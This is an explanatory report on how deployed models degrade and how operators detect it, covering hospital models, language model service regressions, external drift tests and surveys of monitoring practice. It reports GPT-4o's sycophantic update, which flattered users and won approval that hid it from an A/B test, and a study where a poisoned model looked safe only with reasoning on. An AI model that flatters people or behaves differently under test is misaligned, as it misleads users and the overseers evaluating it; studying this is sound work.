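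The calculation does not require withholding treatment from anyone, but it works only if the records show how severe each case was. If doctors judged severity by how a patient looked and did not record it, the estimate will be wrong, and the error will not be detectable from the data. The calculation also fails if doctors treat every severe case, and here it already relies on five people to represent fifty. Balcarcel and colleagues discuss models that include such corrections and predict a patient's risk both with and without a treatment. These models would suit the purpose best, but they need data from randomised trials or strong assumptions about what doctors knew.

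A cruder method is to give less weight in retraining to outcomes that earlier predictions may have influenced, as *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests, or to exclude them altogether. In Adam and colleagues' simulation, excluding every flagged patient came closest to matching the result of removing only the false labels. In Vaid and colleagues' simulations, excluding patients whose predictions staff had acted on only partly restored specificity. Excluding patients also discards the sickest ones, from whom a model can learn the most.

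Operators can also monitor for the loop itself. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) deals with how to tell drift that a model's own predictions caused from drift with other causes. Adam and colleagues propose a simple test for self-fulfilling predictions of death. If such predictions turn false alarms into real deaths, more of the recorded deaths will be ones that the model predicted, so its measured sensitivity will rise. The test compares the sensitivity before and after deployment:

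t = (r₁ − r₂) / (s · √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two sensitivities, s is their pooled standard deviation, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of deaths. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would die even with treatment, and 10 unflagged patients also die. If doctors withhold treatment from all the flagged patients and all 100 die, there are 60 needless deaths, and the model's sensitivity rises from 40 of 50 (80%) to 100 of 110 (91%). The absolute value of t is then about 1.9, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

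A hospital that counted deaths would have seen them rise from 50 to 110. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore want hospitals to track patients' outcomes and changes in treatment as well as the accuracy of predictions. They add that comparing outcomes before and after deployment can mislead, because other policies may have changed at the same time.

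## How do language model services get worse, and who finds out?

Most of the hospital models in the earlier sections got worse while their operators left them unchanged. Companies that run chatbots keep changing theirs, and the best-documented declines in these services are software regressions caused by those changes.

A language model is a neural network that takes a text and computes how likely each possible next token (a word or part of a word) is. Software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude both produce answers this way.

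### From the model to the answer

A language model's answers depend partly on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Companies set most of the weights in pre-training, which takes months. They then teach the model to behave as an assistant in a cheaper stage called post-training, which they can repeat when the model is already in use.

The same model weights can give different answers on different servers. The serving software chooses a server for each request, splits the calculation across many chips and picks the tokens. Some companies also store the weights with fewer digits (quantisation), which makes the model cheaper to run but slightly changes its probabilities.

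The operator also puts a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, in front of each user's message. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which users of the chatbot Grok on the platform X received a version with an altered system prompt. Two were blamed on rogue employees and the third on a bad update. Finally, product settings determine how long the model reasons before it answers and how much of the earlier conversation it receives.

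In ChatGPT, OpenAI controls the model's weights, the serving software, the system prompt and the settings. Other companies rent models through an API, which lets their own software send requests to the model. They write their own system prompts and choose many of the settings, but the provider can still change the weights and the serving software. A fault in the serving software can therefore affect anyone who uses the model, while a fault in one product's settings does not affect API customers. Two people who use the same model through different services may both be right when they disagree about whether it has got worse.

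### Did GPT-4 get worse in 2023?

In the spring of 2023, many ChatGPT users were convinced that it was getting worse. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT, in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* In one test, they asked the models whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime and told them to think step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The March version of GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning, in 638 characters on average, while the June version wrote about four characters and called nearly 99% of the numbers composite.

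Critics replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that this was a change in behaviour, not a loss of ability. The first version of the study had used only prime numbers, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. When the critics tried 500 composite numbers, the March version nearly always called them prime and the June version nearly always called them composite. On this account, GPT-4's default answer had changed, but neither version could tell primes from composites.

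Chen and colleagues' later figures, quoted above, come from a set that is half composite, and the fall still appears. The disagreement most likely comes from the choice of composites. The critics used only products of two primes above 30, which are hard to recognise as composite. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from the composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about 95% of which have a factor below 30. The March version could recognise easy composites, such as numbers that end in 0 or 5.

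Another of their tests supports the critics' main point better than the prime number test does. The task was to count the "happy numbers" in a short interval. (A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1.) When GPT-4 was told to reason step by step, its accuracy fell from 83.6% in March to 35.2% in June. Without that instruction, its accuracy was 27.0% in March and 32.0% in June. The June version was no worse at answering directly, but it no longer reasoned step by step when told to.

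The decline was still real for a customer whose product relied on that request. The critics accept this, and note that software built on a model can break when the model's behaviour changes. For example, the June version of GPT-4 added explanatory text around its code, so a customer's software could no longer run the output directly, even when the code was correct. Chen and colleagues had tested only whether the output ran unedited.

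The study compared two dated versions that OpenAI offered openly, so it is not evidence of a secret change. It also did not find a general decline. Zou, a co-author, told Scientific American for its article *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to say whether either model was getting better or worse overall.

### An update that users liked

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

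The cause was in the model's weights. In this kind of post-training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked good alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

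Before release, OpenAI had tested the update with its evaluations, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule. The results generally looked good, but none of the evaluations measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small group of users got the new version while the rest kept the old one, and the small group seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company released the update anyway, and later called that the wrong decision.

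The A/B test had little chance of catching the sycophancy. It measured whether users approved of the answers, and the update had trained the model to win approval, so sycophancy would tend to raise the score. This resembles the self-fulfilling predictions in the previous section, where a harmful model looked better on the measure its operator used.

OpenAI monitored early usage and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the effect, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day. The detection lag was therefore about three days from release, but some testers had noticed the problem before then, and OpenAI had given their warning less weight than its metrics.

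### Three faults in Claude's servers

In 2025, Claude's answers got worse although its weights stayed the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three separate faults that overlapped in time, all in the serving software.

On 5 August, Anthropic began mistakenly sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for texts of up to a million tokens. A routine change on 29 August to how it spread requests across servers raised the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in that period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some people got repeated bad answers while others saw nothing wrong. For customers using Claude through other companies' cloud services, the share of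 misrouted requests peaked at only 0.18% on Amazon's and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

On 25 August Anthropic misconfigured some servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The servers occasionally gave a high probability to a token that made no sense in context, so some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters and some code contained obvious errors. The problem lasted until 28 August for the models Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, and until 2 September for Sonnet 4.

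At about the same time, Anthropic released new code for picking tokens, which exposed an older fault. The software used a fast, approximate method to find the most likely tokens, and under some conditions this method dropped the most likely one. If a model gives the right next word a 95% probability and the software drops that word, it has to choose among words with a combined probability of 5%. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the problem, but engineers removed it on 26 August because they believed they had fixed the cause. The fault came and went depending on what else was running, and could change when someone switched on debugging tools, so the same prompt might work once and fail the next time. Anthropic reversed the change for the model Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September.

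Users started to complain in early August, but Anthropic at first found their reports hard to distinguish from the ordinary variation in feedback. It began to investigate only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. By then the misrouting had been going on for about three weeks. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September, 30 days after the misrouting began.

Anthropic's own evaluations did not show the decline that users were describing, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and can still complete a test task after a bad token. A fault in 0.8% of requests can also lower an average score by at most 0.8 percentage points, and Anthropic concluded that it had relied too much on noisy evaluations. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's server change. Privacy rules also slowed the search, because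 engineers could not freely read conversations that users had not reported. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), credits users' detailed reports with helping the company find and isolate the faults.

Anthropic added a test for unexpected characters and promised more sensitive evaluations that would run continuously on the servers its customers use. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* quotes a developer, Mike Hearn, who saw no sign of unit tests, which check one small piece of code at a time, and thought they were the obvious remedy. A unit test would suit the token-picking fault well, because there is an exact right answer to which token is most likely, though it might have missed a fault that appeared only under certain conditions. It could not have found the misrouting, because each server was correctly processing requests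 meant for another.

### Six weeks of complaints about Claude Code

In March and April 2026 users again complained of a decline, this time in Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude read and edit a programmer's files over many steps. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the decline to three changes in the product, not to the weights or the API.

| Change | In force | Duration | Result of internal checks before release |
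|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | 34 days | Slightly lower intelligence, much shorter delays |
| Fault that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | 15 days | Passed code review and automated tests |
| Instruction to write shorter messages | 16 to 20 April | 4 days | No fall in several weeks of testing |

The first change was a deliberate trade-off. At high effort, Claude sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. Anthropic lowered the default effort level, explained why in a message inside the product, and let users raise it again. Most kept the new default, but many complained that Claude Code had become less intelligent. Anthropic had correctly predicted the direction of the effect from internal tests, but it misjudged how much users would mind, which accuracy tests could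 not measure.

The second change had a bug. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation, so it has a record of why it made its earlier edits. Anthropic wanted to delete old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for over an hour, to make the session cheaper to resume. Instead, the software deleted old reasoning again at every later turn. As Claude continued working with less and less of that record, it became forgetful and repetitive. The deletions also used up customers' usage allowances faster, because the servers had to reprocess text they would otherwise have kept in memory.

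Anthropic did not catch the fault through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test, or everyday use by its staff. The fault arose only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company. Finding the cause took over a week. When Anthropic later ran its automatic review tool on the faulty code, the new model Opus 4.7 found the error if it could see the related code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

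The last change added an instruction to the system prompt telling Claude to write at most 25 words between actions and 100 words in its final answer, unless the task needed more. After the complaints, Anthropic removed the prompt's lines one by one and ran a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction. The company does not report how much that score varies between identical runs, so the 3% figure is less certain than it appears. The drop was still enough to act on because the instruction was easy to remove.

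Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March, but at first neither its evaluations nor its staff's use of Claude Code reproduced the problems. Many of its staff were using different builds from the public one. Anthropic did not publish the share of traffic each change affected.

Some customers had better evidence than the company. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes how one user, Stella Laurenzo, audited 6,852 session files containing 234,760 actions. She found that Claude more often edited code without reading it first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Both changes would be expected from lower effort and deleted reasoning. She could detect them from records of what Claude did, without correct answers to compare against.

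Estimates of the damage are less useful. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that the security firm TrustedSec measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. This is hard to compare with Anthropic's 3%, which concerns only the shorter messages, and the article does not explain how the firm combined defects, security problems and completed tasks into one number. Nolan also cites the firm Veracode, which found security flaws in 52% of tasks for Opus 4.7 and 51% for the older Opus 4.1. A one-point difference between two models provides almost no evidence about a fault in Claude Code.

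According to Nolan, Anthropic's early statements implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Some users suspected that the company was saving computing power. Anthropic denies that it degrades its models on purpose, though it admits that demand has stretched its capacity. Outsiders can't easily tell a change made for speed from one made to save money, because lower effort achieves both.

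### Are complaints a good detector?

Users alerted Anthropic to the problem in both of its incidents and helped alert OpenAI. Complaints are a sensitive detector of faults that annoy people, and they cover far more kinds of task than any set of evaluations. The share of complaints that reflect a real fault is unknown and probably low.

People complain after releases in which nobody has found a fault. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026. Within a day, according to *‘Absolutely Horrendous’* (2026) on the blog The AI Downside, some users of the forum Hacker News were calling a new Claude model "absolutely horrendous", while others defended the new releases. The blog collects criticism of AI, so its selection of comments can't show how common the view was. Complaints can also outlast a fault. Nolan quotes a customer who wrote, after Anthropic had reversed all three changes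 to Claude Code, that the tool had been barely usable for the past couple of days.

Such false alarms have several possible explanations. In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison doubted that GPT-4 had declined, and thought people were noticing more of its flaws as the novelty wore off (Willison (2023), in *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren’t convinced*). He also complained that OpenAI published no proper release notes. A service with more users also gets more complaints, even if its quality is constant. And once a story about a decline spreads, people may blame the model for failures they would previously have ignored.

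Some faults produce few complaints or late ones. The sycophantic GPT-4o was pleasant to use, at least for the small group in the A/B test. If a model runs inside an automated process, nobody may read its output. InfoQ quotes a Reddit user who observed that a drop in quality is obvious in a conversation but goes unnoticed in an automated pipeline until several tasks later.

Complaints would be much more informative if operators released changes gradually. An operator that gives the new version to a random tenth of its users can compare their complaints with everyone else's. Both groups read the same news and have had the same time to tire of the product, so a difference between them suggests that the change is responsible. Anthropic has promised gradual releases for any change to Claude Code that might trade off against intelligence. The comparison still fails when users like the fault, as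 OpenAI's users did.

Operators sometimes announce a problem before its nature is clear. On 27 October 2026, OpenAI opened an incident titled *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), which covered three parts of its API. In its first notice, the company said it was investigating a potential issue but did not give a cause or the share of traffic affected. "Degraded performance" on a status page can mean slow or failed requests as well as worse answers, so it is too early to count this as another case like Claude's.

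### Testing a rented model from outside

A customer who rents a model can test for changes without waiting for the provider to announce them. The simplest way is to ask the model the same questions regularly, but this soon becomes expensive. Chauvin and colleagues mention a public project, DailyBench, that tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, proposed comparing the texts themselves, without marking them right or wrong. The tester sends the same prompts to a trusted copy of the model and to the rented service, and collects several answers from each. The similarity k of two answers is the number of positions at which they have the same character or token. The test then computes

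D = average k within the trusted answers + average k within the service's answers − 2 × average k between the two sets

Suppose two answers from the same source match at 20 positions on average. If the service runs the same model as the trusted copy, one answer from each source should also match at about 20 positions, so D = 20 + 20 − (2 × 20) = 0. If they match at only 15, D = 20 + 20 − (2 × 15) = 10. To check whether a value of D could be due to chance, the tester repeatedly shuffles all the answers, splits them into two random groups and recomputes D. A customer without a trusted copy can use the service's own earlier answers instead.

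The test detected a typical alteration about three times in four (a median power of 77.4%), using 25 prompts with ten answers to each and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The alterations included quantisation and hidden watermarks. The test did much worse when the only difference was between 32-bit and 16-bit weights.

Gao and colleagues tested 31 services through which nine companies were renting out four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. They compared each service's answers with those of the original model, whose weights Meta publishes. Eleven services gave significantly different answers. The test had a 1% false-alarm rate, so chance would explain fewer than one of these. No audit cost more than a dollar. In one test, Perplexity's version of a small Llama model differed from the original as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

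Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. The host Together AI passed in every case, although it had disclosed that it used quantisation. (Gao and colleagues declare that Liang co-founded Together AI.) Different answers are also not necessarily worse. On a set of programming tasks, the size of the difference in text explained only about 39% of the variation in how much accuracy differed.

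Chauvin and colleagues found a far cheaper test for services that reveal token probabilities. It sends the single letter "x", asks for one token, and records the logarithms of the probabilities of the likeliest tokens. These fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, because other customers' requests affect the calculation, so the test averages several samples from each period. If āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the averages for token i before and after, and n is the number of tokens, the test statistic is

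S = (1/n) × Σ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

They compared three methods on 290 slightly altered copies of five small models.

| Method | AUROC for telling altered models from unaltered ones | Cost of hourly sampling for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Gao and colleagues' comparison of texts | 0.670 | $146 |
| Token probabilities after "x" | 0.915 | $0.14 |

Comparing texts does so badly here because many of the changes were tiny, such as a single step of extra training. Token probabilities did better than the algebra questions, but only by an amount within the margin of error. The difference in cost between those two methods is clear.

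Researchers sent a one-letter prompt every hour for over four months to 189 services from ten companies. They found 37 suspected changes, about one per service every 14 months. Of these, 34 were in models whose weights are public, and none were in the 19 OpenAI services. Nobody has confirmed the changes. The researchers asked four companies about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, although one of these said that it made changes regularly.

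Only 23% of the services reachable through OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, returned the token probabilities the method needs. A provider could also recognise the test prompt and answer it from a stored copy, though it would risk its reputation. The method cannot distinguish a new model from a new chip, or a decline from an improvement.

Faults that affect only some requests are harder to find. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) gives a formula for the number of queries a tester needs:

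m = ln(1/δ) / (ε · q)

When a service sends only some requests to an altered model, the number of queries needed to detect it depends on the share of requests sent there, the chance that one of the model's answers gives it away, and the accepted risk of missing it. In an experiment with a small quantised model, 42% of answers gave it away with the right kind of prompt. If a tenth of requests went to that model, 72 queries would give a 95% chance of at least one such answer. With less suitable prompts, only 6% of its answers gave it away, hardly more than the 5% of ordinary answers that look suspicious by accident.

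If Anthropic's misrouting had been as visible as that, the formula would give about 45 queries at the 16% peak and about 890 at the original 0.8%. Even these figures are optimistic, because among 890 answers about three would be genuine signs of the fault, while about 44 ordinary answers would look just as suspicious. *API-TAIL* (2026) tries to separate the two groups by adjusting for harmless differences that affect all the answers, such as a slightly different degree of randomness, and then counting the answers that still look improbable for the advertised model.

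Replacing a model completely is easier to detect. *KBF* (2026), which tests what a model knows and doesn't know, caught all 155 substitutions and raised no false alarms in 16 controls. But with so few controls, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 17%.

None of these tests would have found the faults in Claude Code if the tester had sent the prompts to Anthropic's API, because the API was working normally. A customer has to test the product it uses, with the same settings. A statistical test would probably have detected a change after the GPT-4o update, but it could not have shown that the new version was sycophantic. Detecting sycophancy requires prompts that test for it and a person or program to judge the answers.

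Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, argues that most studies of drift leave out the error analysis. Suppose a model's rate of harmful answers rises from 0.4% to 0.9%. In two sets of 1,000 answers, that is 4 against 9, a difference that arises fairly often by chance. Kaplan proposes starting with a null test, which compares two samples from the same unchanged model to measure how much they differ. A study that finds no change should also state how large a change it could have missed. Kaplan finds that the published studies of deployed models do not meet this standard. They include one from 2026 that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same API name, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

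In his own experiments, Kaplan trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its behaviour looked the same as that of a copy trained only on correct advice, even when three quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, the same weights gave steadily worse answers as the harmful share grew. These were deliberate changes to a small model, and providers' ordinary updates may not have the same effect. But a customer who tests a model only with reasoning on could approve it, turn reasoning off to save money, and get behaviour the test didn't show.

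## Do operators watch their models, and do they notice failures?

Most operators say they monitor their models. In the American Hospital Association's 2024 survey, 71% of US hospitals reported using predictive AI within their medical-records software. Of those, 79% said they evaluated or monitored models after deployment, but only 58% did so for all or most of their models. Another 18% answered "don't know", which leaves about 3% who said they did neither. The "don't know" share is surprisingly high for a survey that goes to the person who knows most about a hospital's information technology, usually its chief information officer.

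### What "yes" means in a survey

Published figures from this survey can seem contradictory. *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools for accuracy* (McDill, 2025) reports that 61% of hospitals using predictive models in 2023 had checked them for accuracy and 44% had checked them for bias. Other published figures for the same year are 80% for accuracy and 73% for bias.

The most likely reason is that the analysts counted different answers as "yes". Hospitals reported what share of their models they had evaluated on their own data, from "all" to "none". For accuracy, 63% answered "all" or "most", which is close to the 61% that McDill reports. Adding the 17% that answered "some" or "few" gives 80%. For bias, counting only "all" or "most" gives 44%, which matches McDill's figure exactly. Both analyses started from the same 2,425 hospitals, so a difference in the sample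 is unlikely to explain the gap.

The broad count includes a hospital with 20 models even if it checks only one of them. Neither count measures how often a hospital checks its models or what it looks at. Two people interviewed by Owens and colleagues described different practices, but both could truthfully have answered "yes". One, an information chief at a large academic medical centre, said the centre had monitored nothing about five years earlier, so it began by checking each model at least once a year. The other, a physician at another large health system, described checking a tool's performance at some point after putting it into use and comparing the result with the published figures.

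Such checks are better than none, but they find faults slowly. If a hospital checks once a year and faults begin at random times, a lasting fault will go unnoticed for six months on average, even if the yearly check never misses one. A hospital that compares its result with published figures also can't tell whether the model has decayed or never suited its patients.

The survey is more useful for comparing hospitals. In 2024, 62% of hospitals belonging to a larger group monitored all or most of their models, compared with 38% of independent hospitals. Both groups may exaggerate, but hospitals in larger groups would have to exaggerate much more for that to explain the whole gap. About half of the hospitals did not respond. Analysts can adjust for the size and type of those hospitals, but not for any tendency among hospitals that don't monitor their models to skip questions about monitoring.

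### The people who run the models

*Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 91 people in 11 countries who work on machine learning systems. Of these, 77% said they monitored deployed systems. Among all participants, 47% used automated tools, 19% checked by hand and 9% relied on users' feedback.

Seventy percent of participants had encountered problems in deployed systems, most often a decline in output quality. About three quarters of those who monitored their models had encountered problems, compared with about half of those who did not monitor. People who monitor probably see more of the problems that exist, and some may have started monitoring because of a bad experience. One participant in nine neither monitored nor reported any problems, but without monitoring they may have missed some.

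The 77% describes the survey's participants, not the whole industry. Naveed, Grundy and colleagues recruited them through social media, direct messages and a paid survey panel. About a third lived in Pakistan, and two thirds worked in teams of ten people or fewer. The paper also cites an earlier survey of 188 practitioners, which found that most models in real use were not monitored. Both results can be true, because someone who monitors one model out of ten counts as monitoring in the newer survey, while the other nine models count as unmonitored in the earlier one.

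Sixty percent of participants said they took two days or less to identify and fix a problem, and 39% said three days or more, including 12% who said more than a week. These are estimates from memory, and a participant could easily report one day for a fault that went unnoticed for months and then took a day to fix.

### Late labels, false alarms and cost

Comparing predictions with labels is the most direct check, but few teams can rely on it. In six of the seven focus groups held by Leest and colleagues, teams tracked the distribution of the model's predictions, such as the share of customers it flagged. Only three groups described tracking accuracy, which they could do when outcomes came back. A jump in the share of flagged customers shows that something has changed, but not whether the predictions have become worse.

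Some teams use what they know about the world to check their models. One expected about 5% of its cases to be positive, so a jump to 20% would mean a problem with either the population or the model. Such rules take little effort, but someone has to write them down, and in five of the seven groups much of this knowledge was undocumented.

Missing labels were a minor complaint in the survey by Naveed, Grundy and colleagues. Extra work and cost made up 40% of the difficulties participants named, setting up monitors 31%, and connecting them to existing systems 21%. All problems with data, including missing labels, made up 8%. This is weak evidence that labels are easy to get. Only about 31 people answered the question, all of whom already monitored their models, and someone who has given up on labels and watches other signals might not mention them.

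One difficulty participants described was setting thresholds. A threshold that is too tight produces false alarms, and staff who receive many of them stop looking, while one that is too loose misses real faults. The problem grows with the number of things an operator watches. Uber's *D3* (2023), an article by the company's engineers about their data-monitoring system, estimates that covering Uber's most important datasets would take more than 100,000 monitors. If each raised one false alarm every 100 days, staff would receive more than 1,000 a day.

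Uber's engineers deal with this by setting the alert limits wider than the range their forecasting model predicts. They also switch off alerts for measurements that vary too much to forecast. Staff can then take the remaining alerts more seriously, but a fault in a noisy measurement will raise no alert.

One team in the focus groups reduces false alarms in another way, by acting only when several signals move together, such as a rise in missing inputs and a shift in predictions. If two signals each give a false alarm on 5% of days, each will do so about 18 times a year. If they are independent, both will do so on the same day only about once a year. Signals from the same data are rarely independent, so the actual gain will be smaller. The team will also miss faults that affect only one signal.

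Monitoring also costs money and takes staff time. Uber's engineers estimated that setting up all their monitors by hand would take thousands of person-weeks, so they automated the setup. They also combined the calculations, which cut the average computing cost from $1.50 to $0.01 per dataset. Few operators have engineers who could build such a system. Participants in workshops held by Rao and colleagues said qualified experts were hard to hire, and one warned that organisations without enough of them could end up with blind spots and overconfidence.

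Operators who buy or copy a monitoring method get little evidence that it works. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources. Of the 78 that presented a method or tool, 45 contained no formal evaluation, 24 reported tests on stored data or under controlled conditions, and nine evaluated monitoring in live use. For generative AI, most of the evidence came from outside academic journals and included many claims by vendors. The review also found that tools have largely automated detecting problems, but people still do much of the work of setting up monitors and investigating and responding to alerts.

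### Does a monitor or a person raise the alarm?

The best figures on who notices failures come from Microsoft, which runs OpenAI's models for business customers as well as its own AI products. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used the company's records from June 2020 to February 2024 to compare incidents in generative AI services with an equal number from Microsoft's other cloud services. An incident is a formal record of a suspected fault, opened by either an automatic monitor or a person.

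| | Generative AI services | Other cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people reported | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| Incidents that monitors reported | 61.7% | 86.3% |
| False alarms among people's reports | 6.6% | 4.8% |
| False alarms among monitors' reports | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| Average time to contain an incident (Microsoft's undisclosed unit) | 1.12 | 0.65 |

A fault in a generative AI service was almost three times as likely as a fault in another service to be reported by a person rather than a monitor. Part of the reason is that the generative AI services were new. Nearly half were still in development or preview, and engineers had adapted many of their monitors from other kinds of software. The monitors were also less varied, with about 26 different monitors for every 100 incidents that monitors reported, compared with 74 in the other services. Microsoft has had almost three years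 since then to improve its monitors, so the figures may well be better now.

For generative AI, people's reports were also more reliable than those from monitors. The human reports had already become formal incidents, and some came from Microsoft's own engineers, so the 6.6% is a poor guide to the error rate of ordinary complaints about chatbots, many of which are unfounded.

Engineers still contained incidents more quickly when monitors, rather than people, reported them. In one example, a monitor raised an alert when more than 4% of a service's calls had failed over the past hour. The alert listed the errors, including expired login credentials, and linked to a repair guide. A customer who reports that the service "isn't working" provides none of this. Teams passed 14.3% of people's reports to another team, compared with 9.3% of monitors' reports.

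Only 10.7% of the severe incidents that Chen, Yan and colleagues examined in detail involved poor answers. Slow or failing services made up 49.8%, models or equipment that engineers or customers could not put into operation made up 35.7%, and faults in the filters that block harmful content made up the remaining 3.8%. A monitor can easily count failed calls, but it records a fluent wrong answer as a success. Users often reported the poor answers, though the study does not give a figure. People therefore probably reported a larger share of the poor answers than of incidents overall (38.3%), which would fit the faults in Claude that users noticed before Anthropic's tests detected them.

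Smaller organisations rely on people too. A participant in one of Leest and colleagues' focus groups said, "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool", because they get in touch whenever they see an unexpected output. Another group had analysts who constantly watched charts of the system's final decisions. This can work well when the people who use the outputs know what to expect and whom to call, but it fails when wrong outputs look plausible.

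### Before and after monitors at Uber

Uber is one of the few companies to publish detection times from before and after it added monitors. The models that set its fares learn from records of each fare's parts, such as tolls and surcharges for busy periods. When Uber tested a change to its app, the app began to record fares differently, and one part went missing from 10% of sessions in major US cities. A data scientist noticed the gap after 45 days, either by chance or through a manual check. Uber's engineers estimate that a fault of this kind would cost millions of dollars in revenue.

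When all the data disappear, a job usually fails and someone hears about it. Uber's engineers found that incidents with only part of the data missing took five times as long to detect, on average. Their new system therefore calculates simple statistics, such as the share of empty entries, for each important column every day. It sends an alert if a statistic falls outside the range forecast from the previous 90 days.

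The system also makes separate calculations for each city and app version. If a city with 2% of all sessions stops recording tolls, the overall share of empty entries rises by at most two percentage points, which might pass for ordinary variation, but the share within that city rises to 100%.

After Uber had applied the system to more than 300 datasets, the average detection time was two days, which the company calls an improvement of more than twentyfold. That figure is consistent with comparing the new average to the 45-day incident, and such a memorable failure probably took longer to detect than most. By then the engineers had found only a little more than six faults in fares and related data, so the average is based on few cases.

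A large improvement is nevertheless believable, because a daily monitor can find a sudden gap within a day or two, whereas a person may not look at that column for weeks. The gain is limited to faults in the data, since these monitors do not measure whether the fares models still predict well. When Uber's engineers reviewed past incidents, they judged that checks on individual columns could have caught almost half of them.

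### Five months from symptom to cause at Facebook

Facebook quickly noticed a failure in its News Feed ranking software but took months to explain it. The software ranks posts for each user, and part of it is supposed to push down posts that may break the rules or that fact-checkers have marked as false. *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (Heath, March 2022) described an internal company report about the fault.

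In October 2021 Facebook engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in the News Feed. The software was spreading posts from accounts that had repeatedly shared false claims instead of pushing them down, and views of those posts rose by as much as 30%. It also failed to push down some posts that probably contained nudity or violence, and some from Russian state media. The engineers could not find the cause. The surge died down after a few weeks, then returned several times until they fixed the fault on 11 March 2022. Meta, Facebook's parent company, said it had detected inconsistencies five times.

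By this account, the detection lag was short because engineers saw the surge as it began, but finding and fixing the cause took about five more months. An intermittent fault is hard to trace because there may be nothing left to examine once it stops, and any repair that engineers try just before then will seem to have worked. About a fifth of the severe incidents at Microsoft also ended without a repair, which can leave the cause in place.

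The age of the fault probably made the search harder. According to the internal report, engineers had introduced it in 2019, but it had no noticeable effect until October 2021. When a system suddenly goes wrong, engineers look first at recent changes. Here, those changes could have included whatever triggered the fault, which Heath's article does not identify, but not the faulty code itself.

A map of how data move through a system can help in such cases. Two of the seven groups that Leest and colleagues interviewed had one, which their software drew automatically. When fewer cases began reaching one team's model, the team followed the map from filter to filter and soon found the filter responsible. Most of the other groups had to trace faults from memory and by asking other teams.

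The amount of harm the Facebook fault did is less clear. According to the internal report, up to half of all News Feed views had potentially been at risk, but this describes the fault's reach and does not mean that half of what people saw was harmful. Meta said the fault had no meaningful long-term effect, because very few posts were eligible to be pushed down. Carpenter (2022), in *Another Facebook mishap proves it’s too big to manage*, pointed out that the company offered no data for this, and that nobody outside it knew how many posts the fault had affected or how many extra views they had received.

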